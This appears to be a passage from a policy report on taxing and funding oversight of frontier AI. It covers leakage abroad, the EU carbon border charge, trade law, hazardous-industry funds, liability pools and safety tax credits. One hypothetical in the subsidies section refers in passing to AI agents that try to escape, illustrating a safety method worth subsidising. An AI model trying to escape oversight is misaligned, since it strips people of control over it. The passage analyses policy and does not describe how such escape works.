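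The First Amendment restricts only the government, so submission fees at arXiv or a magazine don't raise this problem. AI can also flood public agencies with comments on proposed rules, but a fee for commenting would charge people for petitioning their government.

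## Activity that moves abroad, and taxing at the border

If a tax leads an American developer to train its next model in another country, the United States loses the training run but still faces most of the danger. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the share of activity lost at home that reappears where the tax doesn't apply. If a tax stops ten training runs at home and four more take place abroad as a result, leakage is 40%.

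### What moves and what stays

If one country taxes AI, developers can train in foreign data centers, cloud companies can build their next data centers abroad, and customers can switch to foreign models. Foreign rivals can also catch up while the taxed developer slows down, even if the rivals train no more than before.

Leakage matters most for harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions and catastrophic risk. Water shortages and grid costs stay near the data center, so if a site moves from Virginia to Ireland, Virginians no longer bear them and Irish regulators can decide how to price them. Job losses occur where the AI's customers are, so a support agent in Ohio loses the same job whether the AI runs in Ohio or in Norway.

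### How far to discount the tax

Suppose each unit of an activity does $100 of harm. A tax leads firms to give up one unit at home, a share L of it reappears abroad, and each unit there does h times as much harm. Total harm then falls by only $100 × (1 − hL). The last unit that a firm gives up would have earned it exactly the amount of the tax, so the tax should equal the harm it prevents:

tax = (1 − hL) × marginal external cost

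If half the activity reappears abroad and does 1.5 times as much harm there, the best tax is $25. The table shows the best tax for other cases.

| Leakage | Foreign activity equally harmful | 1.5 times as harmful | Three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | $86 | $79 | $58 |
| 50% | $50 | $25 | None |
| 90% | $10 | None | None |

"None" means hL is greater than 1, so any tax causes more harm abroad than it prevents at home. This could happen with data centers if an electricity tax moves computing from a region where gas plants supply the extra power to one where coal plants do. In that case h is about 2.5, and emissions rise if more than 40% of the computing moves. For water and grid costs, h is zero from the home country's point of view, so the full rate is right even if every site leaves.

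Kay (2025), in *Pollution Taxes and Clean Subsidies in an Open Economy*, derives this rule for a country that can tax only its own polluters, and finds that it should also subsidize clean substitutes, because cheap clean goods displace dirty production abroad. For a small country in the $25 case, the subsidy would be $75. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to help safer models win customers from riskier foreign ones, but that wouldn't directly stop a foreign lab from training.

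The formula treats leakage as gradual, but Faivre and Cen point out that a small tax change can lead a firm to relocate altogether. If moving the hypothetical training run abroad would cost $300 million, the developer would stay and pay a $100 million tax but would move to avoid a $310 million one. The formula assigns no value to delaying a danger, and it assumes that foreign governments won't respond by copying the tax or trying to attract the developers. Kay's model also assumes perfect competition, so the home country loses no monopoly profit when a sale goes to a foreign rival.

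Leakage can be negative. In the two-developer contest, when one developer cut back from five runs to two, its rival cut back by 0.7. That makes L about −0.2, and the best tax on $100 of harm would be about $120. Leakage could also be negative if foreign developers rely on copying the leader, because slowing the leader would slow them too.

Bitcoin mining shows how easily computing can move abroad. China banned it in 2021, and much of it moved to Kazakhstan. The bitcoin network pays out the same reward however many computers compete for it, so when some miners stop, the others earn more and new ones join. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, therefore expect leakage to approach 100%, and they estimate that bans in countries with clean electricity can raise global emissions. They assume that the lost mining spreads over other countries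 in proportion to what each already has. Under the same assumption, an earlier study they describe predicted that a Chinese ban would cut emissions by 0.2%, but it predicted a 4.4% rise if miners went where mining was most profitable.

### The EU's carbon border charge

Since January 1, 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminum, fertilizer and some other goods have owed a charge under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which is meant to match what EU producers pay for carbon permits. Importers must buy a certificate for each ton of emissions from making the goods. The certificate price follows the EU's permit auctions and was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price* (2026).

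Suppose making a ton of imported steel released 2 tons of carbon dioxide. The importer would owe about €151, minus an allowance for the permits that EU producers still get for free. If the foreign mill had already paid a carbon price of €20 per ton of emissions, the importer could deduct another €40. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* explains that the deduction covers only what the mill paid after any refunds.

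An importer that can't document the emissions from making its goods has to use a default value. Smith (2026), in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, reports that the default would cost importers of one kind of Indian steel €254 a ton, and that verified figures might cut that cost to a fifth. Importers will start buying certificates in February 2027.

The charge still affects only about 3% of the EU's imports from outside the bloc, according to the OECD's *What to expect from the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*. On December 1, 2026, negotiators agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel, iron or aluminum from 2028, though the Council and Parliament must still formally adopt the deal (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). Without this extension, a foreign manufacturer could avoid the charge by turning its steel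 into screws before shipping it.

The deal also addresses "resource shuffling", which Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes as a producer sending the output of its cleanest plants to the EU and selling the rest elsewhere. The producer pays less, but total emissions stay the same.

Measured leakage from climate policy has mostly been moderate. The OECD's *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024) finds that extra emissions abroad offset 13% of the cuts at home, perhaps partly because exposed industries received free permits. A later OECD paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers manufacturing in 49 countries and finds median leakage of about 3% and mean leakage of 14%, with much higher rates for basic metals and small open economies. The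 2024 paper found no shift toward imports from dirtier countries, but the later one found that carbon prices made imports more carbon-intensive.

Models tend to predict more leakage than that. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 25 modeling studies, whose estimates range from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Border charges and similar measures lowered the estimates by about 9 percentage points. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) predicts that the EU's charge will cut emissions from making the EU's direct imports by 8.8%, but that higher emissions further up the supply chain will offset part of that cut. Kay notes that a border charge also doesn't apply to goods that are both made and used abroad.

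### What carries over to AI

A foreign AI model's answers arrive over the internet, so they don't pass through customs as steel does. A company that imports coal-fired electricity into the EU needs certificates for it under the EU's carbon border charge, but if a data center just outside the EU uses the same electricity to answer European customers' questions, nobody owes the charge.

Collecting a tax from foreign sellers is much easier than knowing what to charge them. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already tax digital services as consumption and have the seller collect the tax at checkout. To set a charge for a steel mill, an inspector can estimate its emissions from its fuel purchases and output, and can check again the next year. By contrast, a training run is over before the model goes on sale, and a foreign developer could claim to have used a tenth of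 the compute it actually used. An auditor would need the data center's records to check, and a foreign government might refuse to release them.

A tax authority could use default values, as the EU does, and assume that an undocumented foreign model took as much compute as the largest known run unless the developer proved otherwise. But this works only on developers that want customers in the taxing country. Suppose the United States charged the foreign developer of a 10^27 FLOP model the same $100 million as an American one. A developer that expected to earn $150 million from American customers would pay, but one that expected $50 million would leave the American market without making its model any less dangerous.

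The government could spread the charge over sales instead. If Americans were going to buy 100 trillion tokens from the model, $1 per million tokens would raise the $100 million. A developer with few American customers would then pay little and might stay in the market, but the charge would no longer reflect the danger of the training run. The developer could also engage in a form of resource shuffling by selling Americans a distilled copy that took only 10^26 FLOP to train and keeping the large model for everyone else.

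### Taxing AI where people use it

Under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues describe, an AI company would pay a percentage of each customer's bill to the customer's country, wherever the model came from. At a rate of 10%, a $1 bill in Greece would raise 10 cents for the Greek government, even if the company and its servers were American. Moving the servers would not change the tax. Small AI companies would be exempt.

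Their enforcement plan relies on the cloud company that runs the model, which would check the number of tokens in up to three stages:

1. It compares the AI company's reported count with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses, an idea borrowed from the way Norway taxes oil.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how it generates its answers.

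Irwin and colleagues admit that researchers haven't solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now the tax would need the intrusive audits of the third. For instance, a company could hide the tokens its model uses for reasoning or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Two other problems seem at least as serious. The cloud company may be abroad, where the Greek government can't easily demand its records, and many large AI developers run their own data centers, so they would be checking themselves. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, invoices and payment records may be more useful than token counts.

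Even with perfect enforcement, this wouldn't be a tax on dangerous training, because a token tax depends only on what a developer sells. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the token tax with a tax on compute, which would cover training in the countries that adopted it.

The tax is also a weak corrective for job losses, because it would apply only to final consumers. A company that replaces its support agents with AI would be exempt because it is buying a business input, even though this is the kind of automation Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to tax.

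A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers doesn't pay the tax because it doesn't buy tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and building monitoring into the hardware. These measures could reveal a large private cluster, but they would probably miss a small model on an office computer.

### How much frontier AI could move

Nobody has measured leakage from a tax on frontier AI, but a tax on American developers' sales alone would send many customers to foreign models, because switching is easy and some of these models are nearly as good. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI put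 the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

Training runs are harder to move because the chips they need are concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. A run that took 100 days at the American site would take almost four years at the Chinese one.

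Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting American chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent American chips abroad at all. The rule should reduce leakage to China if officials enforce it well.

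It does much less to stop an American developer from training in the Persian Gulf, for example. The simplest remedy is to tax American developers on training runs anywhere in the world, much as the United States already taxes some of the profits of their foreign subsidiaries. A developer would then have to move the whole company to avoid the tax, which would be very disruptive for a saving of $100 million.

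With such a tax, leakage of 20% seems a reasonable guess for training. The tax on the hypothetical run would then fall from $100 million to $80 million, or to $60 million if foreign models were twice as dangerous as domestic ones because nobody could withdraw them after download. Both corrections are much smaller than the uncertainty about the $100 million. Leakage is a decisive objection only if hL could plausibly exceed 1, which at 20% leakage would require foreign runs to be more than five times as dangerous as domestic ones.

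### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally let a country tax imported goods as heavily as similar domestic ones, but no more heavily. For services, the equal-treatment rule applies only in sectors that the country has agreed to open. WTO members also agreed in 1998 not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed that agreement many times. The agreement didn't prevent them from charging domestic and foreign sellers the same sales tax.

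A tax on AI use is therefore easiest to defend under trade rules if everyone pays the same rate. Rebates for safeguards would have to be open to foreign developers, so auditors would need access to foreign labs. A high default charge would be easier to challenge if only foreign developers ever paid it. Trade rules make an exception for measures necessary to protect human life, but the government would have to show that the charge was necessary.

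Retaliation may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, which mostly fell on American companies. In June 2025, Canada dropped its own digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. In any country without a large AI developer of its own, a token tax that exempts small companies would also look like a tax mostly on foreign companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together, since a large bloc is harder to threaten.

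### A common minimum rate

Leakage also falls when countries act together. In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, each additional 10% of world emissions under a carbon price reduced leakage by almost 5 percentage points. One study found that leakage through trade would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort.

Countries that set the tax together also count harm to more of the victims. If the United States counted only the $4 million of expected harm that the hypothetical run does to Americans, and hL were 0.75, its best tax would be $1 million. A group of countries that bore half of the total expected harm of $100 million and reduced hL to 0.1 would choose a tax of $45 million.

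Members of the agreement would need to share only a minimum tax rate. If the minimum were $100 per 10^21 FLOP and a country charged $60, the developer's home country could collect the other $40, so moving the training run would save nothing. The agreement should count only what developers pay after refunds, as the EU does with foreign carbon prices. Otherwise, a government could charge the full rate and then refund it.

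Crediting foreign taxes gives other governments a reason to join, because they can keep money that would otherwise go abroad. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues model the steel and aluminum industries in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* and find that border charges can encourage collective action on climate. Iceland and Norway will join the EU's charge in January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026), though both already had close ties to the EU's carbon market.

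The global minimum tax on corporate profits is a less encouraging precedent. More than 130 countries backed a 15% minimum in 2021, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned companies from its main rules. An agreement to tax frontier AI would need far fewer members, because few countries have the chips and developers. But it could do little without the United States and China, and each would have to believe the other was collecting the tax.

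## Funds paid for by hazardous industries

A government that taxes frontier AI also has to decide how to spend the money. It could use a hazard levy, a compulsory payment by a dangerous industry into a fund for prevention, cleanup, compensation or oversight. The levy can also deter harm. Faivre and Cen list funding oversight as one of their three main reasons to tax AI, because audits and monitoring need money that is hard to find elsewhere.

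Most existing levies on hazardous industries do little to deter risk-taking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, gets nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the annual fee for a reactor has recently been a little over $5 million. That fee doesn't depend on how safely the reactor runs, so it pays for inspectors but gives the owner little reason to be careful.

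### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the US nuclear industry must pay the public after an accident. Operators carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site, at an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds the insurance, the operators of all large reactors split the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if necessary. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total, including the insurance and surcharge, is about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

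No accident has yet triggered the shared payments. The most expensive accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payouts, all from ordinary insurance.

The pool would be too small for a disaster like the one at Fukushima in 2011, which caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. That accident involved three reactors, and the American limit for three is $47.8 billion. The money could also arrive slowly. An owner has to pay no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million for each reactor would take more than six years.

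The shares also don't depend on risk. The pool covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors owes it nothing, while a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor.

### Oil spills and toxic sites

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for cleanup and compensation right away and then tries to recover the money from whoever spilled the oil. Its main source of income has been a tax on each barrel of oil, which started at 5 cents in 1990 and later rose to 9 cents, or about 0.13% of the price of a $70 barrel. The tax doesn't depend on how carefully the oil is shipped, so any deterrence comes from the spiller's liability.

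The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund held $9.6 billion in late 2024, but it can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion for the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. If they had been insolvent, the fund's current limit would have covered about 2% of that amount.

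The tax that finances the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund lapsed from 1995 to 2006 and again in 2019. It expired again on December 31, 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). Letting the tax lapse is defensible if the fund's only purpose is compensation, because the fund's interest alone ($362 million in fiscal 2024) exceeds what it has spent in recent years. But a corrective tax should continue even when the fund is full, because a full fund doesn't reduce the risk of a spill.

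Superfund, which Congress created in 1980, cleans up toxic sites when the polluters can't pay. Taxes on crude oil and 42 basic chemicals provided much of the money. From 1986, so did a small tax on the income of large companies, including those that never handled anything hazardous. All three taxes expired at the end of 1995. The trust fund peaked at $4.7 billion soon afterward, Chemistry World reports, and the last of the tax money was gone by the end of fiscal 2003. General taxpayers then paid for most of the program.

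Congress brought back the chemical tax in July 2022 and the oil tax in January 2023. The chemical tax returned at twice its old rates, or 44 cents to $9.74 a ton. The oil tax is 18 cents a barrel in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) puts receipts from the two taxes at about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2024, less than half the $2.5 billion the government had forecast. A bill introduced in February 2026 would repeal the oil tax (Bennett-Steele, *Lankford backs bill that would cut oil tax for Superfund cleanup*, 2026).

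The Superfund taxes can't deter pollution that happened decades ago, and they don't depend on whether a company has polluted. A company that did pollute may owe both the tax and the cost of its own cleanup. The strongest argument for the taxes is that some companies that are solvent today will be bankrupt when their waste needs cleaning up, so it makes sense to collect from them now.

### Vaccines and banks

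The US taxes routine vaccines at 75 cents per dose for each disease they prevent, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. The money compensates people with vaccine injuries. They must apply to a federal program before they can sue the manufacturer, but the program doesn't require them to prove negligence. Since 1988 the program has paid out roughly $5 billion, and its fund has more than $4 billion left. Claims often take years, partly because the 1986 law that set up the program allowed only eight officials to hear them. The law also capped payments at $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, and Congress left these caps unchanged for decades as prices rose.

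The vaccine tax originally varied with the expected cost of injuries. It was $4.56 for a dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but 29 cents for polio. Congress switched to the flat rate in 1997. That probably did little harm, because vaccines also protect people who don't take them, and the tax wasn't meant to discourage vaccination. A flat rate would be a more serious fault in a levy on AI, because deterrence is a large part of its purpose.

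For almost 60 years, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charged every bank the same rate for deposit insurance, which let reckless banks pass much of the cost of their risks to careful ones. After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC to charge riskier banks more. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such system, which began in 1993 and sorted banks into nine groups according to their capital and their examiners' ratings. The safest banks paid 23 cents per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents.

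That range was too narrow to match the differences in risk, as the FDIC knew, but charging weak banks the full price might have pushed some of them into failure. The agency relied partly on examiners' judgment because examiners often know things that aren't in a bank's published accounts. An AI levy based on outside evaluations of each developer would also have to rely partly on judgment.

Within a few years the risk-based system had almost stopped working. Once the insurance fund reached its target size, the law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks. For almost ten years, more than 95% of banks paid nothing, until Congress changed the law in 2006.

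In 2026, established small banks pay between 5 and 32 cents per $100 of a base roughly equal to their total liabilities. In June the FDIC proposed cutting both ends by 2 cents because the fund had grown past its legal minimum, according to Summers of the Kansas City Fed. This would be much less damaging than the old exemption, because a bank that moved from the riskiest end to the safest would still save 27 cents per $100.

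The FDIC's deposit insurance fund held $153.9 billion at the end of 2025 (Gentry 2025, *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*). By the third quarter of 2026 it equaled 1.50% of insured deposits (Foster 2026, *FDIC says insured banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter*). The fund could cover many bank failures but not the collapse of the whole industry. In 2009 its balance fell to more than $20 billion below zero, and the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

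### Paying for a site that never opened

From 1983, nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund. In return, the Department of Energy promised to start taking away their used fuel by January 31, 1998, but it never did. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010.

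A federal appeals court made the department stop collecting the fee, which fell to zero in May 2014. The fund still has more than $40 billion, but the department can spend it only if Congress approves the spending each year, and Congress mostly hasn't. Power companies have won more than $10 billion in damages for the cost of storing the fuel themselves, and general taxpayers pay those damages.

This fee on nuclear power was better designed than most, because a reactor that generates more power also produces more waste. It failed because the government collected the money before settling whether anyone would accept the waste site.

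| Fund | Charge tied to the payer's own risk? | Paid before or after harm? | Liability capped? | Money protected from other uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident pool | No. Large reactors owe equal shares. | After, apart from insurance premiums | Yes, at about $16.3 billion per accident | There is no money to divert until an accident |
| Oil spills | No | Before | Usually, though a spiller can lose the cap | Partly. Up to $150 million a year is available without a new vote. |
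| Superfund | No | Mostly after, and often by companies that didn't cause it | Not for cleanup costs | Mostly, since the taxes returned |
| Vaccine injuries | No, since 1997 | Before | Yes, for pain and suffering and for deaths | Yes, for awards |
| Deposit insurance | Yes, since 1993, though hardly at all for almost ten years | Before, with extra charges after a crisis | Insurance stops at $250,000 per depositor, per bank and type of account | Yes |
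| Nuclear waste | Roughly, through the power generated | Before | The government took over the duty to dispose of the waste | No. The money is stuck. |

### A pool of AI developers

A pool like the nuclear one would give AI developers a financial reason to watch each other. Suppose five developers, each with $800 billion of assets, agree to cover one another's accidents. One of them has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1.6 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $160 million a year. If the accident happens, that developer pays first, and the other four split whatever it can't afford equally. Its expected cost is $80 million a year, and each of the others has an expected cost of $20 million a year.

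If inspections halved the risk and cost each of the four companies $5 million a year, each would save $10 million in expected payments, so they would have good reason to insist on inspections. Without the pool, a rival's accident would cost them nothing directly.

The order of payment affects whether a developer invests in safety. If all five paid equal shares from the first dollar, each would expect to pay $32 million. A $35 million safeguard that halved the risk would save the careless developer only $16 million, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard. When it has to pay first, the same safeguard saves it $40 million. Price-Anderson uses equal shares for everything above the first $500 million, although a reactor owner also loses an expensive plant in an accident.

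Nuclear operators monitor each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and compare their performance. But Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes the institute's influence largely to the fear that one more accident anywhere would turn the public and regulators against every plant. A shutdown would cost an owner far more than $166 million, so the pool may have contributed little to this monitoring.

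AI developers also compete more directly than most power companies do. An inspector from a rival could copy a developer's methods or exaggerate its faults to slow it down. The pool would need independent inspectors who report problems to a regulator and keep trade secrets from the other members.

The pool could not cover the $10 trillion catastrophe. On paper the five developers are worth $4 trillion, or 40% of the damage. But most of an AI company's value comes from the profit investors expect from future AI. If governments responded to the catastrophe by halting frontier development and the companies lost 90% of their value, the pool could pay only $400 billion, or 4%. Each developer would also lose most of its value whether or not it belonged to the pool, so membership would give it little extra reason to prevent a rival's catastrophe.

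Hazardous industries should therefore pay in advance for the worst disasters. Bank regulators have a related reason to collect early. FDIC staff warn that raising premiums during a downturn would make banks cut back further when doing so would hurt the economy most.

### What the proposed AI funds would pay for

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposes an AI Horizon Fund, which would take contributions from leading AI companies. His *AI for America* proposes spending the money on apprenticeships, community college courses, more generous unemployment insurance, and better power and water systems. His office's *Kelly Releases AI for America* adds "responsible deployment" to the list. The spending wouldn't need a vote each year, which would avoid one of the Nuclear Waste Fund's problems.

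Kelly sets no rate and leaves the source of the money open. The options include charges on large-scale use of power, water and land, on profits from AI-powered advertising tools, or on windfalls from AI. The choice would largely determine whether the levy works as a corrective tax. A charge on scarce water would encourage companies to use less of it, but a charge on advertising profits wouldn't reduce any of the burdens the fund is meant to relieve. The Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* describes the plan as a turn from regulation to redistribution, which seems fair.

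Other proposals also focus on jobs and wealth, including Casar's jobs program and the public shareholdings that Bridgewater and Sanders want. Faivre and Cen report that OpenAI recently revived its chief executive Sam Altman's idea for an American Equity Fund, which would share out the gains from owning AI capital.

None of these proposals is mainly a fund for the victims of an AI disaster. Trout's plan for a government insurer and Trout and colleagues' proposal for an insurer owned by frontier developers come closest. Faivre and Cen would use some tax revenue for oversight, and they suggest that a tax on water or energy could pay for a database of mental health incidents involving chatbots.

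A tax on AI training runs could raise a reasonable amount for oversight. At $100 million per run, five runs a year would raise $500 million, about half of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends. But the right tax rate may not raise the right budget for inspectors. If the tax cut the number of runs from five to three, revenue would fall to $300 million, although the remaining runs might need just as much checking. Congress should therefore guarantee the agency a minimum budget and make up any shortfall from general revenue.

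### A license to do harm

People may feel entitled to do something once they have paid for it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied Israeli day-care centers that began charging parents a small fine for picking up their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. A large enough fine would presumably have reduced them, and companies are less likely than parents to feel guilty in the first place. The greater danger with AI is that officials relax because the industry has paid.

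Unlike a fine, the Price-Anderson Act caps liability for a nuclear accident, and critics call the cap a subsidy. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $90 billion of damage. The expected harm is $900,000 a year, of which about $740,000 is above the $16.3 billion limit. A large reactor might sell $320 million of electricity a year, so on these invented numbers the subsidy is only about 0.2% of its revenue. The industry still regards the cap as a prerequisite for building reactors in the United States, probably because investors care about the chance of losing everything as well as the average loss.

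The same $16.3 billion cap would work much worse for AI. The hypothetical training run has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so its expected harm is $100 million. Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay $8 million in damages. The cap would reduce that to $163,000. Congress could justify such a cap only if the developer paid a tax that covered the rest of the $100 million.

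The oil spill fund is a better model because it pays victims quickly and then seeks to recover the money from the spiller. An AI fund with the same right of recovery would preserve most of the incentive that liability already gives developers.

### Capture by the industry

A levy gives the companies that pay it a strong reason to lobby for a lower rate. Banks complained about their premiums once the FDIC's deposit insurance fund had passed $1 billion, and in 1950 the FDIC began giving them rebates. Nuclear developers have won concessions too. Under a 2024 law, companies seeking approval for advanced reactors pay the NRC a reduced hourly rate, according to the Federal Register's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Some concessions may be good policy, since new designs could be safer.

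Expiry dates make capture easier. When the oil and Superfund taxes came up for renewal, their opponents could end them by blocking a new law, without needing the votes for repeal. An AI levy should stay in force until Congress repeals it, and its rate should follow the estimated harm, regardless of the fund's balance.

The small number of frontier developers adds to the problem. If five companies paid equal amounts for an oversight agency, one could threaten to leave the country, which would cut the agency's budget by a fifth. Kelly wants industry to give guidance on spending, but also wants protection from business pressure. Developers could reasonably advise on which training courses workers need, but they shouldn't help choose their own inspectors.

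### A fund too small for a catastrophe

If the fund collected exactly the expected harm, $100 million from each of five runs a year, it would need 20,000 years to save $10 trillion, ignoring interest. The deposit insurance fund, which dates from the 1930s, holds about 1.5% of that amount.

The tax can still deter, but saving most of the revenue for a catastrophe that the fund could never cover would achieve little. A reserve of perhaps $10 billion would help the victims of smaller disasters when those responsible are bankrupt or unknown. Spending the rest on prevention could do more good. If inspections costing $100 million a year halved the risk from all five runs, they would avoid $250 million of expected harm.

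## Subsidies and tax credits for safety work

Developers neglect some kinds of prevention because most of the benefit would go to other people. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a new method for catching AI agents that try to escape. The method would save the developer $15 million and, once others copied it, save rivals and the public another $60 million. It is worth almost four times its cost, but the developer would lose $5 million by paying for it. The $60 million is a positive externality, a benefit to outsiders, and the textbook remedy is a subsidy.

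A corrective tax gives a developer a reason to make its own models safer, but no reason to publish a method that makes its rivals' models safer. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and in effect gave the design away. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel argues that governments should reward AI companies for sharing safety methods in the same way.

According to *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. That ratio doesn't prove they spend too little on safety, because training a model costs far more than most research. OpenAI's record is better evidence of underspending. In 2023 it promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but Arbel writes that the team got only 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team less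 than a year later.

### Subsidy, tax or refunded fee

For one more unit of care, a subsidy works exactly like a tax. In the hypothetical training run, $10 million of extra testing would save outsiders an expected $50 million. The government could cut the developer's tax by $50 million if it did the tests, or pay it $50 million for doing them. It could also charge every run a $50 million fee and refund the fee after the tests. The developer comes out $40 million ahead by testing in all three cases, but the total cost of the run differs. (The table leaves out liability.)

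| Policy | Developer's cost for a tested run | Government's revenue from a tested run |
|---|---|---|
| Tax equal to the expected harm | $2.06 billion | $50 million |
| $50 million fee, refunded after testing | $2.01 billion | None |
| $50 million subsidy for testing | $1.96 billion | −$50 million |

A tested run costs society $2.06 billion, including the $50 million of expected harm that remains. Only the tax makes the developer pay that full cost. With the subsidy, the developer would go ahead with a run worth $1.97 billion, which it would have turned down without government action.

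William Baumol and Wallace Oates showed in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* that paying firms to pollute less can increase total pollution, because the payments keep more firms in business. Suppose five AI developers each do one training run with $100 million of expected harm. If a subsidized safeguard halves the harm from each run, the total rises only if the number of runs more than doubles. But if the safeguard cuts the harm by just 10%, a sixth run raises the total from $500 million to $540 million.

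Eyal-Cohen and Arbel consider it an advantage that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. That helps politically, but it also means that training runs whose risks outweigh their benefits still go ahead.

### The 25% credit

*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on managing the risks of more capable models. The credit would end after ten years. The group took the idea to Republicans in March 2025, when they had almost no appetite for new AI regulation, according to Axios.

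Suppose a developer's safety spending rises from $100 million to $140 million. A 25% credit on all $140 million costs the government $35 million, while the same credit on only the $40 million increase costs $10 million. Either credit pays the developer 25 cents for the last dollar it spends.

The government also has to ask how much of the increase the credit caused. If spending would have risen by $30 million anyway, the credit produced only $10 million of extra safety work. Each extra dollar of safety work then costs the public $3.50 under the broad credit and $1 under the narrow one.

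The group seems to propose the broad credit, because Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* applies the 25% to all $40 million of a developer's qualifying spending in a worked example. The requirement to spend more than the year before then creates a cliff. A developer that spent $100 million every year would get nothing, while one that alternated between $60 million and $140 million would get $35 million every second year for the same amount of research.

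A credit for increases in safety spending gives developers little incentive if the baseline is last year's spending. An extra dollar this year earns a developer 25 cents but raises next year's baseline, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At 8% interest, the developer gains less than 2 cents. Congress made a similar mistake in the original research credit of 1981, which compared each company's spending with its own average over the previous three years. Congress switched to a fixed base period in 1989.

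Fixed dollar baselines don't suit fast-growing companies either. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. If a developer spent $100 million on safety and that spending only kept pace with such growth, it would reach about $390 million a year later, and the developer would earn a credit of more than $70 million on the increase. A better baseline would be the share of the developer's total research spending that went to safety in a past year.

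The rate may also be too low. The $10 million of tests in the hypothetical run would save the developer only $4 million in expected damages. A 25% credit cuts the cost of the tests to $7.5 million, so the developer would still skip them. The credit would have to exceed 60% to change its decision. The incentive in Haykel's example is even weaker, because it exempts $10 million of income from tax. At the 21% corporate rate, that exemption is worth $2.1 million, about 5% of the safety spending in the example.

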